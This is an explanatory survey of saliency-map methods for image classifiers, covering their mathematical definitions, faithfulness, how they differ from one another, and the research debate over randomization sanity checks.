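# Whether saliency maps faithfully explain image classifiers, and how open-source toolkits evaluate them

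## What a saliency map shows and what would make it faithful

A saliency map is a grid of numbers covering an image. Each number scores how much one pixel or small region mattered when a computer program classified the image. The program might label a photograph "gazelle" or grade eye disease from a retinal scan. Software usually displays the grid as a heatmap, with bright colours where the scores are high. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps or sensitivity maps. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) traces the technique to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Researchers have since developed many alternative ways to compute the maps.

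A retina specialist may want to see which marks on a scan led to the classifier's grade before relying on it, and an engineer may suspect that a classifier gets its answers right by using a shortcut. Both need a saliency map that is faithful to the classifier. Yet Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) point out in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that popular methods give inconsistent scores for the same classifier and image. The field also has no agreed account of what a correct explanation would be. Someone with two different maps of the same decision therefore first needs to know what each map measures.

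### The numbers a map is made from

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier as two functions: a feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a shorter list of learned features, followed by a classifier head, which turns the features into a prediction. The head produces one raw number for each class, called the logit or class score and written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. It can be any real number.

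Most classifiers then convert the logits into softmax scores, which are positive and add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, their softmax scores are 0.73 and 0.27. If the second logit drops to 0 while the first stays at 2, the first softmax score rises to 0.88, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. This matters when choosing whether to explain the logit or the softmax score.

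The last ingredient is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of an output with respect to each input. Each pixel's entry is how fast the output changes when that pixel alone changes by a tiny amount. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries in a single pass from the output back to the image. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, while saliency maps keep the weights fixed and use gradients with respect to the pixels.

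A saliency method takes a classifier, an image and a target class and returns an array of scores. The ten methods below all work on a trained classifier, and none of them changes its predictions.

### Ten ways to compute a map

The plainest map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman reasoned from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ is a fair measure of how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. For colour images Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels:

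$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In a linear classifier with no constant term, these products add up to the class score, so each can count as a pixel's contribution. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the image format codes black as zero, black pixels always score zero. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will still show nothing on the ball.

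Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of evidence. Black is the usual choice. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled in each pixel:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

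Here $F$ is the output being explained. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which they found accurate to within 5%. They advise comparing the total with the difference in output and adding steps if the two disagree.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the resulting maps:

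$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image because raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative at one pixel while they changed an image by amounts too small for a person to see. The derivative swung sharply, though the classifier gave the right label throughout. They conjecture that much of the speckle comes from these swings and that a local average is more meaningful. They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 samples added little.

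Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) presented Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. The method changes how gradients pass backward through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation sets the gradient to zero at a ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also sets it to zero where the gradient itself is negative. The maps are crisp, but they can miss pixels that count against the class, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) observe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

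Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A_k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\omega_k$, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\Big), \qquad \omega_k = \mathrm{mean}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k}\Big)$$

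Software then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image. Multiplying the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map gives a sharper variant, Guided Grad-CAM.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. The basic rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it, so the total stays roughly constant down to the pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, without the small terms some variants add for numerical stability, the original LRP rules give the same map as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

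Two of the methods need no access to the network's interior. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013): cover one patch of the image, record how far the class score falls, move the cover and repeat. Petsiuk and colleagues' *RISE* (2018) covers many places at once. The program draws a large number of coarse random masks, enlarges and shifts them, multiplies the image by each mask $M$ and averages the outputs, with more weight for a pixel in the masks that left it visible:

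$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\, f(x \odot M) \cdot M_i \,]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}$$

When masks are binary, this is the mean prediction over the masks that keep pixel $i$, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

Vision transformers are built differently. They cut the image into patches and mix information between patches through attention, a table of weights that gives, for each patch, how much it draws on every other. An additional element, the class token, gathers information from the patches and feeds the classifier head. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies these tables across the layers. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, the program first averages the parallel attention heads of layer $\ell$ into $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ and mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because each layer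 also passes its input straight through:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The row of $R$ for the class token gives one score per patch. No class appears in the formula, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical. *AtMan* (2023) adds that rollout does not use the model's output distribution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) claims only that $R$ describes propagation through attention, not that it tracks the network's internal states exactly.

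### The same function, several correct answers

A function with two inputs is enough to show how far these definitions can diverge. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

and let the "image" be $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. Think of two pixels, either of which is enough by itself to establish the class. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation, the state in which an output has reached its ceiling and further evidence cannot raise it.

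At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either input leaves $f$ at 1. The gradient is therefore $(0, 0)$, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise of 15% of the range, only about one sample in a million would bring the sum below 1, where the gradient is nonzero.

Removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, because $f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1$. An occlusion map is therefore blank too. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are removed.

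Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from baseline to image, through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. Both partial derivatives are 1 while $\alpha < 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5 and the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. They add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$.

Random masking, as in RISE, gives another pair of scores. Suppose each mask keeps each input with probability one half. The output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is visible, so $x_1$ scores 1, and by symmetry so does $x_2$. A third input with no effect on $f$ would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores on the same map.

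| Calculation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Question to which this is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Does the output move if this input changes slightly? |
| Removal of one input | 0 | 0 | Does the output fall if this input goes and the other stays? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to this input, along a straight path? |
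| Random masking | 1 | 1 | What is the average output when this input is visible? |

All of these numbers are correct. A person who rejects the gradient map because it leaves both pixels blank is using "important" to mean "responsible for the difference from a black image", and the objection is valid under that definition. But the zeros are better for judging whether erasing a single pixel would change the decision.

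Methods that divide the full change in output from the baseline among the inputs can still assign different shares. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller input that limits the result. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages what each adds, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

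Guided Backpropagation has a more serious problem with the first function. A network can compute $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with identical outputs for every input. In the first network, the backward signal reaches the ReLU as a negative number, so the rule discards it and the scores are $(0, 0)$. In the second, the rule discards only the signal through the ReLU branch and keeps the signal along the direct route, so the scores are $(1, 1)$. The two maps differ because of wiring that has no effect on any prediction, and it is hard to name a question about the function's behaviour to which both maps are correct answers.

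### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible to the degree that it matches the evidence a person would expect. A map may be both when the image is easy and the classifier is sound, which is one reason people confuse faithfulness with plausibility.

A faithful map can look wrong to a viewer when the classifier has learned something odd. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the snow. A viewer who expects ears and muzzle would think the map was broken and prefer one that highlighted the animal's face, which would hide the fault. Finding such faults is a main reason to draw saliency maps, and a method chosen for how its maps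 look is likely to miss them.

Much of the early work nonetheless judged maps by eye. *SmoothGrad* uses visual coherence as one of its two criteria, for example whether highlights fall on the object and not the background. It reports that, across 200 inspected images, its maps were more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. It also acknowledges that there was no ground truth, and that the scattered pixels of a raw gradient map might accurately describe what the network does. If they do for a given network, smoothing removes accurate information. The comparison shows that SmoothGrad maps are easier to look at, but it does not test whether they are more faithful.

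Comparison with a human annotation has the same problem. Researchers sometimes draw a box around the object and measure how much of the map's total falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues counter that context can be real evidence, and show a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlights the leaf. They also give an example from a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The map gave positive scores to the rim of a lesion and negative scores to its interior, which suggests that the network relied on the boundary. A doctor asked to mark the evidence would presumably shade the whole lesion, but that mismatch would be weak evidence that the map was wrong.

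User studies give limited evidence of faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. People could not have done this if the maps depended only on the image, so the maps must carry some information about the network. But this does not show that the network used the highlighted regions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to the output of some saliency methods. They also found that certain methods are insensitive to most of what the network has learned.

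### Two properties that share the name "sensitivity"

The literature uses the word "sensitivity" for properties that have little to do with each other, and in one case for opposite virtues.

A map has model sensitivity if it changes when the classifier's learned weights change. This is desirable because a map that stays the same whatever the network has learned cannot describe what it has learned. A map has stability if it changes little when the image and the prediction change little. This is usually desirable, and Nguyen and colleagues list it as a requirement separate from fidelity. Some papers measure the lack of stability and call it "sensitivity", so high sensitivity is good in some papers and bad in others.

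The two properties are independent. Adebayo and colleagues give the linear function $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. This map changes whenever the weights change and is the same for every image. An edge detector is fairly stable but has no model sensitivity. The raw gradient of a deep network depends on the weights but can differ greatly between two images that look identical.

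Instability does not always mean that a map is unfaithful, because the function itself may have a sharp corner. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$. Just below $x = 10$, gradient times input gives the input a score of 0. Just above, the score jumps to slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to 0. The derivative jumps from 0 to 1 there, and the map reflects this correctly. Anyone who finds the jump unacceptable needs to measure something other than the local derivative. Shrikumar and colleagues object to the jump, and their method, DeepLIFT, scores differences from a reference instead, so its score rises from 0 without a jump.

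Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" in another sense. Under their axiom "Sensitivity(a)", if an image and the baseline differ in one input and produce different outputs, that input must get a nonzero score. "Sensitivity(b)" requires a score of zero for any input the function does not depend on. Both axioms are rules for assigning credit to inputs and do not concern retrained weights or slightly altered images. The plain gradient breaks Sensitivity(a) whenever the output has saturated.

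### Why there is usually no true map to compare with

For ordinary classifiers, nobody has a correct saliency map to test a method's map against, and more careful measurement would not provide one.

One obstacle, which Wang and colleagues note, is that an image has as many unknown scores as inputs but only one prediction to constrain them. For the photograph described earlier, completeness gives one equation in 150,528 unknowns, and infinitely many maps satisfy it. The worked example has the same problem. If $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ does, the gradients along that path give all the credit to $x_1$. The resulting scores, $(1, 0)$, have the same sum as $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both pairs satisfy completeness.

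The other obstacle is that "importance" has no settled definition, as the table of answers above shows. Wang and colleagues give a common causal definition, that a feature is important if removing it changes the prediction a great deal. But removal also alters the image in other ways, they note, and the classifier may respond to that damage. Sundararajan and colleagues met this problem when they tried to evaluate their method experimentally. If the score drops after they erase the highlighted pixels, the map may be right, or the score may have dropped because the network never saw such an image in training. They found no empirical test that could separate a fault of the method from a fault of the network or an effect of the alteration.

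They responded by arguing from axioms, on the idea that perhaps only one method has all the properties a good method must have. Besides completeness and the two sensitivity axioms, their list includes implementation invariance (networks with identical outputs get identical maps, which Guided Backpropagation violates, as described above), linearity (the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps) and symmetry (interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores). Symmetry rules out the bent path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. The mathematics is sound, but choosing axioms that single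 out one method also means choosing one meaning of "important", so the proof doesn't help a user who needs a different meaning.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object instead that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth function, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and a version of Sensitivity(b) must equal a gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. With one further continuity assumption, they bound the remainder by a quantity that grows with the function's curvature. For a nearly linear network, every method that satisfies the axioms therefore gives almost the same map as gradient times input, and may share its faults. It is less clear how much this matters for real image classifiers, because the remainder could be large. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and a ReLU network has sharp corners, where curvature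 has no finite limit. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity from the list and build their own framework, in which different starting choices again lead to different methods.

Testers can check one property of a saliency map at a time. They can randomize the classifier's weights and see whether the map changes, alter the image imperceptibly and see whether the map stays the same, or remove the highlighted pixels and record the classifier's output. In special cases, a researcher can also build a classifier whose evidence is known in advance, so that something close to a true map exists. Open-source toolkits automate many of these checks. Failing one can be enough to rule out a method for a particular purpose. Adebayo and colleagues recommend rejecting a method if it doesn't respond to something the task depends on. Passing is weaker evidence, since a map can have one property and lack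 the rest. Nguyen and colleagues find that none of the metrics in use is an absolute standard.

### Settings that change the map before any test

Every saliency method leaves some choices to its user, so two people can run the same method on the same classifier and image and get different maps. A test result applies to the map that a particular set of choices produced.

The first choice in computing a saliency map is the target class, which usually defaults to the class with the highest score. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the maps for "monkey" and "spoon" are different and equally legitimate. When a classifier mislabels an image, an engineer may want maps for both the wrong label and the correct one, because they explain different things. Attention rollout does not let the user choose a target class.

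Next is the choice between logit and softmax score. The derivative of the softmax score is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

so a softmax map subtracts the evidence for all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. With two classes, "wolf" and "husky", a pixel that raises both logits equally shows up on the logit map and vanishes from the softmax map. Each is defensible: the logit map concerns evidence for a husky, the softmax map evidence for a husky rather than a wolf. The softmax derivatives also shrink when the classifier is confident. At 99% in a two-class problem the common factor is about 0.01. The founding papers went different ways. Simonyan and colleagues used logits, on the ground that a softmax score can rise merely because other classes fall, though they made that argument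 about a related technique for generating typical images of a class. Sundararajan and colleagues defined Integrated Gradients for outputs between 0 and 1 and showed softmax scores beside their maps.

Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the baseline. In the worked example, changing the baseline from black $(0, 0)$ to mid-grey $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes the attributions from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0)$, because the function already equals 1 at the grey baseline and there is no difference to share out. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. Black and random noise both qualify, but they give different maps. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against, and sometimes to compute scores for several baselines.

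Some methods have an implicit baseline that the user doesn't choose. Gradient times input measures from an all-zero input, and what that input looks like depends on how the images were preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images from which they had subtracted an average, so an all-zero input represented the average image rather than a black one. On such a network, gradient times input leaves near-average pixels blank.

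Many methods give positive scores to pixels that raise the output and negative scores to those that lower it, and a display can keep the signs or show absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They explain that the sign of a gradient often depends on context. A dark ball on a bright ground gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark ground gives a positive one, although both are evidence of a ball. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive gradient does point to the class, so the sign is worth keeping. Signs also matter when a program merges the three colour channels. If a pixel scores +0.3 in red, −0.3 in green and 0 in blue, taking the largest absolute value gives 0.3 and makes the pixel prominent, while summing the scores gives 0 and hides it.

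The last step is normalization. A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the others, and a colour scale that includes them leaves the rest of the map nearly black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Adebayo and colleagues rescale each map to the range from −1 to 1, and acknowledge that this hides the fact that Integrated Gradients scores add up to a meaningful total. Rescaling each map separately also prevents readers from comparing the strength of scores between images. If the highest score is 0.9 on one map and 0.009 on another, both peaks look equally bright.

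## Checking that the map depends on the trained weights

Testers check a saliency map for model sensitivity by randomizing the network's trained weights and seeing whether the map changes. This randomization test needs no annotated images or known correct map, so it is a sensible first check. Adebayo and colleagues gave the test its standard form in 2018, and researchers have since debated what its results mean.

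### The procedure

In the basic version, the tester computes a map for one image using a trained network, replaces weights with random values, recomputes the map and measures how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the last layer, which produces the logits, and worked back towards the input, leaving the layers they had already randomized as they were. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the cascade had 17 steps, each replacing all the weights, biases and normalization variables in one block of layers. In layer-by-layer randomization, they randomized a single layer and left the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

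Another version of the test randomizes the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two small training sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and trained new networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorizing, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The tester then compares the maps from this network with those from a normally trained one. If someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans, and a network trained on them produced the same maps as before, those maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

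The results below rely mainly on two measures of similarity. Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders, giving 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on signed scores and once on absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps by their average, their variance and how their values vary together, and identical maps score 1. To see what unrelated maps would score, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

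### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that these two methods' maps did not change however much of the network was randomized. In one example, they used a network that estimates bone age, and its Guided Backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or completely random.

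A bug in the 2018 code caused part of that result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that it had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when randomization reached the early layers. This casts some doubt on the X-ray example, where every layer was random. Fixing the bug did not remove the failure on later layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same.

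For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attribution values. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird in their example image. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

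A four-pixel example shows why. Suppose two black background pixels and two white pixels from a digit have values $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. If the trained network's gradient is $(0.5, -0.2, 0.8, -0.6)$ and a random network's is $(-0.3, 0.9, -0.7, 0.5)$, gradient times input gives $(0, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$ for the trained network and $(0, 0, -0.7, 0.5)$ for the random one. With absolute values, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs, it is −1, and over many random networks it would average zero. Multiplying by the input sets the background to zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape appears in both maps and the weights affect only the values inside it.

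Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from this multiplication. They ran the cascade on an Inception network with ordinary Integrated Gradients and with a version that omits the factor $(x - x')$. Without the factor, SSIM after randomization was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer onwards. Signed rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions. They used at most ten images, but the explanation follows from the formula, since the factor contains no weights. They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. Without it, the scores no longer add up to the change in output, so this version is useful as a diagnostic but is not a straightforward replacement.

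Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure, and a test that used SSIM alone would have failed it. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest, alongside Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM enlarges a very coarse grid, and two smooth, blurry maps look similar in any small window.

The label test divided the methods similarly. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit was still clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general.

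### The comparison with an edge detector

Some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier, so it would fail every version of the randomization test. When Adebayo and colleagues ran one on three ImageNet photographs, some of the edges fell on features that a person would take as evidence for the class. By SSIM, the methods closest to the edge detector were Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also responded least to randomization. The researchers also blacked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before.

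A very small network shows where the edges come from. It applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ across a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the nine neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge some are on and some are off, and the gradient changes. The outline therefore appears for almost any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that stacked layers behave in a similar way.

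The comparison explains how a map can look convincing without depending on the classifier. A map full of edges may still be accurate, because the classifier may well rely on edges. The tester has to change the classifier to find out whether it does.

### Why some backward rules lose the later layers

Two mathematical analyses explain the failures, one for Guided Backpropagation and one for a family of rules that includes popular forms of LRP.

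Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a small network with random weights: one layer of $N$ filters, then ReLUs, then a dense layer that produces the logits. Consider a single patch $y$ of the image. Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters $w^{(i)}$ that responded to the patch, each multiplied by the positive part of its weight $V_i$ in the dense layer. With many filters the sum approaches an average:

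$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max(V_i, 0)\; w^{(i)}\, \mathbf{1}[w^{(i)\top} y > 0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)]\; \mathbb{E}\big[w\, \mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0]\big] \;\propto\; y$$

A random filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly. When many such filters are averaged, their differences cancel and the resemblance remains, so the sum reproduces the patch. The target class affects the sum only through the positive parts of the weights $V_i$, which have the same average for every class, so the sum doesn't depend on the class. The plain gradient keeps the sign of $V_i$. These signed weights average zero, so the result is noise, as expected for a random network.

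The argument works because filters cover small patches. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1. They also tried a network in which every hidden unit is connected to the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units, it gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

In a trained network, whose filters are not random, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the filters respond to some patches, such as those with edges, and block others. When Nie and colleagues randomized the dense layers of VGG-16 but kept the trained convolutional layers below them, the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the maps differed far less with Guided Backpropagation than with the gradient. They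 then altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby". The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed. The panda example is better evidence against Guided Backpropagation than for the gradient, because raw gradients can change sharply between near-identical images even when the label stays the same.

Sixt and colleagues analysed rules that pass back only positive relevance. One variant of LRP does this, as do two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, and the map is

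$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix $c\,\gamma^\top$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by this matrix gives $(\gamma^\top v)\, c$, which points along $c$. The relevance arriving from later layers can therefore change only the overall size or sign of the map, and normalization then removes the size.

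The convergence can be fast. If every layer multiplies relevance by the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ become $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ after one layer. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, rises from 0 to 0.80. It reaches 0.976 after two layers and 0.997 after three.

Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence in real networks by replacing the relevance at a late layer with random vectors and tracking how similar the vectors became as they were propagated back toward the input. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules they tried brought the vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT did not, and neither did the original LRP rule, which amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but it lets each influence the other during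 propagation. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing the suspected cause produced the expected effect.

Their most useful experiment for practitioners left the trained weights unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on the same image. For the converging methods, the two maps had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. With positive-only LRP on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

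One common fix uses the original LRP rule in the dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps change when the weights are randomized. But Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers could only brighten or dim broad regions, not change which details stood out within them. They think the problem went unnoticed partly because standard image datasets show one object per image, so there is seldom a second class to compare.

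### Whether the images hide the difference

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the standard test can fail a method unfairly. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then look alike whatever the method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because each has one centred object.

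Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradient maps both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both differed from the maps of a random network. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

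The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, so it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training but not how reliably it does so. It is also compatible with the theory. Yona and Greenfeld's random networks were random in every layer, including the early filters, which Guided Backpropagation does depend on. A network trained to ignore circles may learn filters that stop responding to them, and the map would reflect that change. None of the experiments randomized only the later layers, where Sixt and colleagues and Nie and colleagues located the failure.

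### Noise and unchanged features

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) objected to using the randomization test to rank methods. It started from the finding that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP scored badly on that test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a removal test, which covers the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the class score falls. The removal test used three ImageNet networks and filled the covered regions from a blurred copy of the image.

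One cause lies in SSIM. For two map patches $A$ and $B$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance between its two maps is zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. In a test where low similarity counts as success, noise therefore gets the best possible score. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, in which noise scored close to zero, agrees with this. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so some of their apparent success may come from noise and not from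 any dependence on the weights.

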